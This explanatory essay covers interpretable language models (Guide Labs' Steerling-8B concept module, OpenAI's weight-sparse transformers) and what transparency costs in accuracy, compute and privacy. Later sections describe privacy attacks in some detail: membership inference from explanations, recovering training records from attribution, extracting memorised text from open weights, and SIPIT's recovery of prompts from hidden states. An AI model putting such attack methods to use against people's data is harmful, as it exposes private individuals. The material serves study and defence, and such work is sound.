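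The study gives only a weak reason to doubt that named concepts will serve as reliable controls, because it tested them on a model that couldn't do the task. Its results don't count against the short rule lists and scorecards that Rudin recommends, where a clerk can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the result. The most successful method should trouble people who explain models after training, because it subtracts one average from another and can be used without understanding how Qwen recognises a hazard.

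### Where steering has worked

Guide Labs reports better results from its own tests. Nguyen added each of 100 concepts to 20 neutral prompts and had a language model grade the 2,000 continuations. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, but the score for text quality fell by 16 percent. The concepts can therefore change what the model writes about.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closer to correcting an error. In the company's test, the base model gave harmful replies to 80 percent of prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. Guide Labs then suppressed the concepts involved and copied in the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that", which cut the rate to 29 percent. The company says this beats training on 10,000 corrective examples, but that comparison used a Llama model, so it doesn't show how well that training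 would work on Steerling-8B. The rate of harmful replies also doesn't show whether the model started refusing harmless prompts.

Steering a model towards refusal is also easier than steering it towards a correct diagnosis, because every harmful prompt can receive the same reply and the engineer can steer in one direction for all of them. In triage, the model has to treat a missed overdose differently from a routine prescription request, and steering it to treat one as more urgent will tend to make it treat the other as more urgent too.

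Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answers alone and using the probe as a separate monitor that would pass suspicious cases to a person. This avoids the question of whether the model uses the information, but the probe would have to work on real messages, and the study's real messages include only 12 hazards. Even if the probe caught all 12, it could still miss about one in five hazards in other messages.

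## What readability costs in accuracy and computing power

Steerling-8B did badly on Basu and colleagues' medical cases, but the experiment can't show whether its readable concepts were the cause, because Qwen, the ordinary model that did better, came from another company and was trained on different data. To measure how readability affects accuracy and computing needs, a developer has to train two models that differ in little else. Guide Labs has done this on a small scale with its layer of named concepts, and OpenAI has done it with models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

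### What people mean by a trade-off

People who say that readability reduces accuracy may mean that a readable model predicts text worse than an ordinary model trained with the same computing power, or that it needs more computing power to predict text equally well. They may also be thinking of the labour of working out what the model's parts mean, which may be needed however accurate the model is.

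Researchers can convert a gap in predictions into computing power, because loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers spend more:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from a series of models. Madsen and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.060 for ordinary next-token models. Suppose a readable model's loss is 1 percent higher at every value of $C$. To match the ordinary model's loss, it needs $1.01^{1/0.060}$, or about 1.18, times the computing power. If its loss is 5 percent higher, it needs about 2.3 times as much.

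### How Guide Labs made its list of concepts

Steerling-8B needed a list of concepts before training began, and Madsen and colleagues found no suitable existing list. Lists of single words miss broader topics, and features from a sparse autoencoder may not match anything a person would recognise.

They therefore made their own. They took 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents and gave each passage 10 to 15 tags. A passage on catching rare Pokémon, for example, got tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 14 million different tags. Another program grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be in the same cluster. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts.

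The team then had to mark which concepts occur in each of the 11 billion passages of training text. People would need about 15,000 working years to do this at ten seconds a passage, so the team trained a small model for the job. A language model rated the relevance of the labels out of 5. The concepts assigned through the original tags averaged 3.50, and the small model's labels on new text averaged 2.94. Steerling-8B therefore learned from labels that were, on average, less relevant than those used to build the list.

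Labelling by machine replaces most of the labour with computing power. The small model has about 0.6 billion weights and had to process 1.5 trillion tokens. At two operations per weight per token, that is roughly 2 percent of the computing power used to train Steerling-8B. This is a small addition, especially as Guide Labs can reuse the labels for later models.

A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster that means nothing to people, so Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with human annotators. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ that were unusually common in its passages, ranked by

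$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "galaxy" makes up 0.5 percent of the words in passages about an astronomy concept and 0.005 percent of words overall, its lift is 100, meaning it is 100 times as common in those passages. Nine people named each word list they were given, from a set covering 100 concepts, and rated how clearly the words formed one concept. They saw a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses, called the words incoherent or noisy in 17 percent, and rated the rest as borderline.

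Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other annotators scored 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team had picked them. The machine-written names thus fit the words at least as well as the human ones, although the test covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts.

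This study compared concept names with words in the training text, so it didn't test the trained model. To do that, the team had a language model rate how well each sampled concept's name matched the tokens whose scores that concept raises most. The average rating for Steerling-8B was 3.77 out of 5.

### What the concept module does

The concept module sits between the model's last layer and the table that turns hidden states into token scores. It reads the final hidden state $h$ and gives each concept a value between 0 and 1. Each concept also has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The module multiplies each direction by the concept's value and adds up the results:

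$$h = \sum_{i} k_i K_i + \sum_{j} u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the values and directions of the named concepts, and the $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of the roughly 100,000 unnamed ones. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is what the concepts do not reproduce. This is why the concept scores in the kettle example add up exactly.

The program randomly drops parts of the remainder during training to keep the model from relying on it. It also often replaces the model's predictions of named concepts with the labels from the training text.

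The module accounts for about 4 percent of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model. In the smallest test models, which had around 10 million weights outside the module, it accounted for 89 percent. Doubling the length of the hidden state doubles the size of the module but quadruples the weights in each ordinary layer, so the module's share falls as models grow. Madsen and colleagues expect it to be below 1 percent at frontier scale, which assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length. If larger models need more concepts, as Amodei's guess that even a small model has a billion or more would suggest, the share will fall more slowly or not at all.

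Steerling-8B can trace a piece of its output to three kinds of source, including the prompt and concepts. It traces output to the prompt with a method called integrated gradients. A program replaces a word's numbers with those of the mask, moves them back to their original values in small steps, and adds up the effects on the output's score. The program traces output to concepts by adding up each concept's contribution over all the tokens in a passage.

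The third trace leads to training passages that resemble the output. The program searches an index of all 11 billion passages for the most similar ones. The index stores the small labelling model's representations of the passages rather than Steerling's, so another network has to translate between the two. In a test with 1,000 passages taken from the index, the search returned the right passage among its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that the search works, but Madsen and colleagues make clear that similarity doesn't show that a passage caused the output.

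### What the scaling runs found

Guide Labs tested the concept module's effect on performance by comparing four families of models. One family predicts the next token in the usual way. Another uses diffusion, filling in masked tokens a block at a time, as Steerling-8B does. The other two add a concept module to these designs. The largest computing budgets were about a thousand times the smallest.

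The team set four computing budgets for each family of models. At each budget, it trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that all of them used about the same computing power. It then estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget and how quickly this loss falls as the budget grows. In a second calculation, it estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text.

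| Model family | Exponent $\alpha$ | Estimated floor | 90 percent range for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

In the scaling analysis by Madsen and colleagues, the module's overhead appears as a change in the exponents, so the gap between the concept models and the ordinary models changes as the budget grows. This conflicts with their description of the overhead as a "small, fixed" offset. With exponents of 0.070 and 0.060, the concept models gain about 2 percent on the ordinary models each time the budget grows tenfold. For diffusion, the gain is about 4 percent. If these trends continued forever, the concept models would overtake the ordinary ones.

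The team doesn't predict this. It thinks the slopes are too steep because the module takes up most of the smallest concept models, which raises their loss. This is plausible, and if it's right, the runs mostly show that disadvantage shrinking as the models grow. Some gap could remain even after the disadvantage disappears, and a developer would want to know its size. The floors don't settle the matter either, because the ranges with and without concepts overlap.

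The team then used its small concept models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The prediction was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so Steerling gave the correct tokens about 10 percent less probability, on average, than predicted. The forecast was fairly good, but it was based only on other readable models. To measure how much readability reduces accuracy at 8 billion weights, Guide Labs would also need an ordinary model of that size, trained on the same text.

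Comparing each design with and without concepts also leaves out the drawbacks of choosing diffusion. Guide Labs preferred diffusion partly because it provides the mask needed to trace outputs to the prompt, but it has a shorter track record than next-token training. Steerling's main training run masked more and more of the text. Past the halfway point this hurt the model, and its score on the MMLU exam questions fell by about a quarter from its peak. It ended the run at 29.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

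A shorter second stage of training addressed this with a steadier rate of masking and more mathematics and code. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, the new mixture raised the MMLU score to 41.6 percent. The second stage also trained the model to respond to steering, because about a third of the concepts tested after the main run had stayed inactive when researchers tried to strengthen them. These problems were partly mistakes that a later developer could avoid, but they still took up training time, and a developer using an established next-token recipe might never have had them.

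The same runs also suggest that models become more readable as they grow. Models with more computing power did better on all four of the team's measures, including how closely they matched the concept labels and how little they relied on the remainder. But the fitted curves explained only 49 to 75 percent of the variation between models. A more detailed calculation, which treated model size and amount of text separately, explained more, but it greatly underestimated how much the named and unnamed concepts would overlap in Steerling-8B. The measures also track how well the module works, which is only part of whether a person can understand the result.

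### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the benchmark average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computing power. If those models averaged 60 percent, for instance, Steerling-8B would score about 54 percent. Guide Labs ran this evaluation on its own model.

The result shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, which was far from certain, but it is a poor measure of how much the module reduces accuracy. By the power law for ordinary models, cutting computing power to between a half and a sixteenth raises the loss by 4 to 18 percent, so Steerling would probably have trailed even without the module. But its training text may have been better than some of its rivals', since Guide Labs chose its main source because it gave the best results among public data sets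 of that size. Better data could hide the module's effect on accuracy, or the lack of computing power could account for the whole shortfall.

How much readability Guide Labs gained also depends on how much of each prediction goes through the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues put the concept module's share at 87.6 percent and the remainder's at 12.4 percent, but the module's share again includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts add 5 points to a score, the unnamed ones 1 and the remainder 1, the module's share is 86 percent. The share is the same if the named concepts add 1 point and the unnamed ones 5, although a reader would then understand far less of the prediction.

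In preliminary tests on models with about a billion weights, Guide Labs removed the remainder and sent everything through the concepts. The models lost so much capability that Guide Labs kept the remainder. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that making a model readable reduces its capability. The small offset in the scaling runs applies to models that keep the remainder, so part of each prediction can still bypass the concepts.

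Even with a low-overhead concept module, a frontier model would do most of its computation in layers nobody can read. OpenAI's researchers tried to simplify those layers, but their approach added much more overhead.

### Models with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. A zero weight carries no information between two parts of a model, so someone tracing a computation can ignore it. Because each neuron has only a few connections, the model is also less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

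The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained only on Python code. After every training step, a program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the others to zero. If it keeps half the weights in a row containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, the row becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The program forces hardly any weights to zero at first, then gradually increases the number. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero.

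The researchers tested whether this makes the models easier to follow by writing 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and looking for the smallest circuit that could do each one. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads and writes information. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value, so it no longer responds to the input. A separate training process then adjusted the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. The researchers usually accepted a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

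Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar overall loss on Python code. Switching off only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task, so the model does depend on that circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to where the closing mark belongs.

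Such detail can help researchers predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

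### What the sparse models cost

When the researchers set more of a model's weights to zero without changing its size, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became worse. They called the best available combinations of circuit size and prediction quality the capability-interpretability frontier. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because a wider model offers more places to put each connection.

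This improvement requires more computing power because today's graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. They have to either process the zeros in those blocks or switch to much slower circuits that can skip them. On Nvidia's H100, the block circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second and the slower ones about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run.

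The main training of Steerling-8B took Guide Labs about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. If it had required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, the same processors would have needed about 6 to 57 years. This is only an illustration, because the 100-to-1,000 range comes from much smaller models, but it explains why the researchers don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They had not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

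Studying the circuits also took a lot of human work. Researchers spent about a day on each of the three they studied closely, which they had picked because they looked simple. Amodei expects a large model to contain millions of circuits. At a day each, a million would take 4,000 working years. Gao and colleagues hope AI systems will eventually do this work.

Because sparse models need so much computing power, OpenAI's researchers also tried using them to explain ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing one and connected the two with "bridges", small networks that translate the hidden states of one model into those of the other. During training, they ran part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, and optimized for results that matched the original model's predictions.

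The researchers could then change a readable part of the sparse model and transfer the change to the ordinary model. When they altered the part that records the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark instead of a double one. A similar change to the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. The ordinary model had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it may lose some of the information the ordinary model uses.

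### Whether the remaining weights have meanings

A small circuit can still contain connections that nobody understands. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore examined nonzero weights one at a time. Their program sets a weight to zero, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule describing those places.

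For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". To test such a rule $f$, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculates

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies. In this example, the recovery was 100 percent. When the weight was active everywhere except at those two words, the recovery was zero, so the rule covered every place the weight mattered. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75 percent of the effect and apply to no more than half of the text, and its opposite could recover at most 25 percent.

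| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same design and training text. On the stricter test, the share of weights with a reliable rule is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Even so, about nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights fail. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches neither column.

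Some weights may have failed because the rules were too simple. Most rules depend on a single token, and none could express a condition such as "inside an open quotation". The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher pass rates. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their method saves much human labour but needs about 100 candidate rules for every weight. This is feasible for a model with tens of thousands of nonzero weights, but would take a great deal of computing power for one with billions.

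### What would settle the question at larger scale

All these results come from models far smaller than the best commercial ones. To find out whether larger models can be readable without losing accuracy or needing more computing power, a developer could train pairs of models at several sizes. The models in each pair would share a design and training text, but only one would have a concept module. The developer would then work out how much more computing power the readable model needs to match the other one.

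Suppose a readable model needs 1.3 times as much computing power as a black-box model to reach the same accuracy at one billion weights, 1.1 times at 8 billion and 1.02 times at 70 billion. The extra computing would then nearly disappear as models grow. If the ratio stayed at 1.3 at every size, readability would add 30 percent to the computing bill, which is a large sum for a frontier developer. If it rose from 1.3 to 1.6 and then 2.2 across those sizes, that would support the view that readable models must fall behind.

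These comparisons would mean little if the larger models became less readable. A model could perform better by moving information from the named concepts to the unnamed ones, so the developer would have to report the share carried by each group. The developer could also repeat the test without the remainder. If the drop in capability shrank with size, large models might be able to send everything through concepts. The developer should also compare each pair on benchmarks, since Steerling's MMLU score fell for much of its main training run while its loss stayed roughly level.

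Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than comparable dense models. Better software and training methods could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues argue that scattered weights will always be less efficient to process than solid blocks, even on hardware designed for them. They also consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, the work of explaining them would keep growing even if sparse models needed little computing power to train.

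## What transparency costs in privacy

Transparency gives people more information about a model, and some of it may be about private individuals. How much privacy those individuals could lose depends on what the developer reveals, which might be an explanation, some training examples, the weights or the hidden states.

### How an explanation can reveal who was in the training data

Someone who already has a copy of a person's record may try to work out whether a developer used it to train a model, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with diabetes, anyone who confirms that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has diabetes.

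Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations make this easier. They concentrated on gradient explanations, which give a number for each input:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the model's score for its answer, and $x_i$ is one input, such as a patient's age. The value $\phi_i$ measures how fast the score would change if that input changed slightly.

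Training tends to make a model confident about the records it learns from. A small change to one of those records then hardly affects the score, so all the numbers in the explanation are close to zero. New records more often lie near a boundary where the model's answer changes, and there the numbers are larger. The attacker therefore measures how widely the numbers spread around their average $\bar{\phi}$:

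$$\text{Var}(\phi) = \sum_i (\phi_i - \bar{\phi})^2$$

Suppose the model explains one record with the numbers 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, and another with 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. The spread is 0.0006 for the first record and 0.56 for the second, so the attacker guesses that only the first was in the training data. The attacker chooses the cutoff by training "shadow" models on similar data and finding the value that best separates the records those models were trained on from other records. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible cutoff.

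Shokri and colleagues tried this on six data sets, and it worked on two of them.

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the explanations reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
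| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The models for diabetic patients and census incomes did about as well on new records as on their training records, so an attacker had little difference to detect. The image models had memorised a great deal, but their gradients varied so much from one picture to the next that the spread was a poor clue to whether a picture had been used in training.

This pattern is reassuring about many of the readable models that Rudin recommends. A list of three rules that works as well on new defendants as on those in its training data has little room to memorise anyone, even though the whole model is public. A large decision tree could reveal more. If only one training record reached a certain endpoint, anyone who knew that person's answers to the questions leading there could learn their outcome from the published tree.

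An explanation also adds less risk if the attacker can already see more direct evidence that a record was in the training data. When Shokri and colleagues gave an attack the model's loss on each record, which is usually lower for training records, adding the explanation did not improve the attack. The extra risk is therefore greatest for a service that gives an answer and an explanation but not its probabilities.

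Two other explanation methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, gave the attacker no help in these experiments. Both query the model on many altered copies of the input and combine the results. Shokri and colleagues suspect that the altered copies are so unlike real data that the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its training. They consider this a flaw in the explanations, because a good explanation should reflect when a model has memorised a record.

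### Why the number of false alarms matters

In these experiments half of the candidate records were in the training data, so an attacker who guessed at random would be right half the time. For real attackers the share is usually smaller, which makes their guesses less reliable. Suppose someone has 1,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack that flags 60 percent of those 100 and 40 percent of the rest would flag 60 records correctly and 360 wrongly, so only 14 percent of its flags would be right.

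A more cautious attack might flag 5 percent of the members and 0.1 percent of the non-members. It would find five members and make 0.9 false accusations on average, so about 85 percent of its flags would be right. It would miss the other 95 members, but the five it exposed would still lose their privacy. Privacy researchers therefore often report what share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only one non-member in a thousand. Random guessing would find 0.1 percent of members at that setting.

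In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. Their attack used only the explanations, not the model's answers or probabilities. They then looked for ways to make the explanations less revealing. The table gives the percentage of members the attack found for six of the methods, at one false alarm per thousand non-members.

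| Explanation method | Photographs, before | Photographs, after | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4 | 14.2 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9 | 0.3 | 43.5 | 15.9 |
| SHAP | 5.0 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 0.3 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

LIME and SmoothGrad had seemed safe in the earlier experiments, but with photographs they were among the explanation methods that leaked more private information. Anchors, which looks for the few parts of an image that are enough to determine the model's answer, leaked the most.

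To reduce the leakage, Ben Hmida and colleagues used a program that searched for settings that revealed less, such as ones that divide an image into fewer, larger regions. If a method had no settings, the program edited the finished explanation instead. Suppose an explanation assigns four parts of an image the values 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. Clipping might lower the 0.9 to a maximum of 0.5, and masking sets the two smallest values to zero. The program then adds a little random noise to all four. A reader can still see which part mattered most, but the attacker loses the extreme values and faint patterns that distinguish training records.

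### How far to trust the DeepLeak figures

The attack achieved the high success rates in the table after Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it with non-members from a different distribution than the members. When they drew both from the same distribution, as earlier researchers had, the attack found only 0.07 to 0.52 percent of members. The attack may therefore have learned partly to distinguish two kinds of image, which is easier than detecting membership.

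The attacker also started with part of the real training set. When the researchers withheld this data, the rate for LIME on photographs fell from 10.3 to 4.6 percent and for SmoothGrad from 10.4 to 5.7 percent, although the rate for a related method, VarGrad, rose. They ran each attack 20 times with different random starting points and reported the best run, which is a sensible way to look for a worst case, but a typical attacker should expect a lower rate.

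We also don't know how much the defences harm the explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues say that explanations lost less than 3.3 percent of their usefulness on average, but they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that assigned zero to everything would be perfectly stable but useless. They also considered a measure of faithfulness, but dropped it because its values ranged from tens to tens of thousands depending on the method. So we know that the edited explanations were usually stable, but not that they still identified what produced the model's answers. The defences also have no formal guarantee, so a better attack could defeat them.

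### Explanations that show training records

Some explanations expose training data without any need for inference, because they consist of training data. Training-data attribution answers the question "why this output?" by pointing to the examples that influenced it. In the version that Shokri and colleagues tested, the influence of a training record $x$ on the model's answer for $y$ is

$$I_y(x) = L(y, \theta_{-x}) - L(y, \theta)$$

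where $L(y, \theta)$ is the loss on $y$ with the ordinary weights and $L(y, \theta_{-x})$ is the loss after training again without $x$. The explanation then shows the user the few records with the greatest influence.

Some explanations show the training records that most influenced the model's answer. A training record often strongly influences the answer about itself, so an attacker can submit a record and check whether the explanation includes it. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data. For a model trained on data from 2,000 diabetic patients, this attack identified 33 percent of the training records when the explanation showed one example, and 63 percent when it showed five. For census income data, the figures were 10 and 21 percent.

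Unusual people tended to be more exposed, because a model can't learn much about them from anyone else's records. In the diabetes data, explanations that showed five examples revealed every record of a child under ten, but there were only about four such records in each experiment (0.2 percent of the data), so the exact rate is unreliable. In the census data, however, records of Black people were revealed less often than average, and records of people under 20 almost never were. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to how easily the model could predict these people's incomes from their race or age.

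An attacker may also not need to start with anyone's record. Shokri and colleagues designed an algorithm that submits a made-up input, notes which record the explanation reveals, and then looks for inputs on which that record has no influence, where a query has to reveal a different one. On a collection of dog and fish pictures, each described by 2,048 numbers, it recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training examples. It recovered only about 4 to 5 percent of the diabetes and census records, which contain far fewer values and so leave the algorithm less room to search.

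These were simple logistic regression models, because retraining a large model without each record in turn would be impractical. Systems like Steerling-8B avoid the retraining by looking up training passages that resemble their output, but they would still expose any private passage they displayed. Developers can reduce this risk by training only on public text or by showing users a passage's source without its contents, though hiding the contents makes the explanation harder to check.

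### Membership inference on language models

All these experiments used classifiers, most of them trained on the same few thousand records many times. The shopping model, for instance, was trained on its 10,000 records 50 times. Developers usually train a large language model on each passage only once or a few times, among billions of others, so any one passage should affect the model less.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how faint it is. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with up to about one billion weights, on random halves of a large pool of web text. For any passage, they could then compare models that had seen it with models that had not:

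$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{loss} \mid \text{passage in training data})}{p(\text{loss} \mid \text{passage not in training data})}$$

If the target model's loss on a passage is three times as common among models trained on the passage as among models that weren't, $\Lambda$ is 3 and the passage was probably in the training data. A value of 1 is no evidence either way. Most experiments used 128 comparison models for each target, which would be far too expensive for someone attacking a commercial chatbot. The results therefore suggest an upper limit on how well cheaper attacks would work against models like these.

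Hayes and colleagues report the probability that the attack scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The attack had at most modest success against models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, with probabilities from 0.547 to 0.699. The probability was 0.553 for the model with about a billion weights, lower than for one with 85 million. Repeated training made the attack much stronger, raising the probability for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

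Of the 1,000 passages that the attack flagged most confidently, 713 had been in the training data. But half of all the candidate passages had been in the training data. If only one in ten had been, a flag based on the same evidence would be correct about 22 percent of the time. The attack did better on longer passages and on those the model had seen late in training. It classified many passages differently when the researchers changed the order of the training text.

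Membership inference is therefore a modest threat to a passage that appears once in a huge training set. The threat may be greater when a clinic takes a finished language model and trains it further on a few thousand patient letters, going through them several times, because this is closer to the conditions in which the attacks on classifiers succeeded. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, and when Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, larger models were more vulnerable.

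They did not test whether explanations help an attacker. If language models behave like the classifiers, an explanation will give little extra help to an attacker who can already calculate the model's loss on a passage, as anyone can with open weights.

### What open weights add

Someone who can tell that a passage was in the training data may still be unable to extract it from the model. Hayes and colleagues gave their 140-million-weight model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 flagged passages and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 exactly. Among the flagged passages that were in the training data, the highest probability was about one in 100,000.

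An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting that passage once. Those attempts may also produce thousands of other plausible continuations, and an attacker who doesn't know the original would have trouble telling which one was real.

Small differences in confidence per token compound over a 50-token sequence. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 80 percent, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in 70,000. At 98 percent per token, the probability is about 36 percent, and six attempts are enough for a 90 percent chance of producing the sequence at least once. A model reaches that level of confidence only with text it has memorised closely, perhaps because the text appeared in the training data many times.

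Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to find text the model has memorized from its training data. Someone using a company's chatbot has to write prompts, and the company can limit the number of requests or filter the answers. An attacker with the weights can run the model once on a suspected passage and get the probability of every token. They can test millions of passages this way in private, then focus on the ones with high probabilities.

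Hayes and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which Cooper and colleagues extracted memorised pieces of copyrighted books from open-weight models. Larger models can therefore reproduce some training text, even though this small model reproduced none of its flagged passages with meaningful probability. A famous book has probably been copied online far more often than a private letter, so we can't infer from the books how easily a model would reproduce the letter. But a developer still can't assume that weights are free of personal text merely because they are a list of numbers.

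Not all data protection authorities have treated a language model's weights as personal data. In 2024 the Hamburg commissioner argued that they are not, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. That position is easier to defend for a passage that appeared once in the training data than for one the model can reproduce word for word.

### Why different prompts leave different hidden states

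People who type prompts face a more direct risk. Researchers who use probes or sparse autoencoders need to collect the hidden states that prompts produce. These states are not necessarily anonymous, even though they look like long lists of meaningless numbers.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means here that the probability of an exception is zero when a developer starts with random weights and trains in the usual way.

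A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows how the argument works. Suppose one prompt produces the hidden state $2w$ and another produces $w^2$. The two are equal only if

$$w^2 - 2w = 0$$

which happens when $w$ is exactly 0 or exactly 2. Someone who draws $w$ at random from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting either value.

The proof extends this to real models in three steps. First, every operation in the model is a type of smooth function called analytic, so the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts is analytic too. That distance is therefore either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Second, Nikolaou and colleagues show that the distance isn't always zero by constructing, for any two prompts, a setting of the weights that gives them different hidden states. Third,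 they prove that an ordinary training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but can't squash a region with volume onto the zero-volume set. Since the model can receive only a finite number of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

The proof ignores the rounding that real computers do, so two hidden states that differ in theory could be the same in practice. To check, the researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts (about five billion pairs) in six language models and found no matches. They counted two states as a match if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and the closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. Storing the weights with much less precision did not create any matches either.

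### How someone can recover a prompt

The proof shows that the hidden states determine the prompt, but someone still has to work out which prompt it was. Trying every possible text is infeasible because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search by using the fact that each position's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point.

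Suppose the vocabulary contains only "fever", "cough" and "rash", and the prompt is "cough fever". The attacker runs the model on each word and finds that only "cough" matches the first stolen hidden state. The attacker then runs "cough fever", "cough cough" and "cough rash", and finds that "cough fever" matches the second state. With GPT-2's full vocabulary, recovering 20 tokens takes at most about a million trials. The researchers' program, SIPIT, needs far fewer because it uses gradients to try the most likely tokens first.

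To do this, an attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small without error, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. It also perfectly recovered 10-token prompts from low-precision versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama. The last token's hidden state alone should also identify the whole prompt, but the researchers leave the search for an efficient way to use it to future work.

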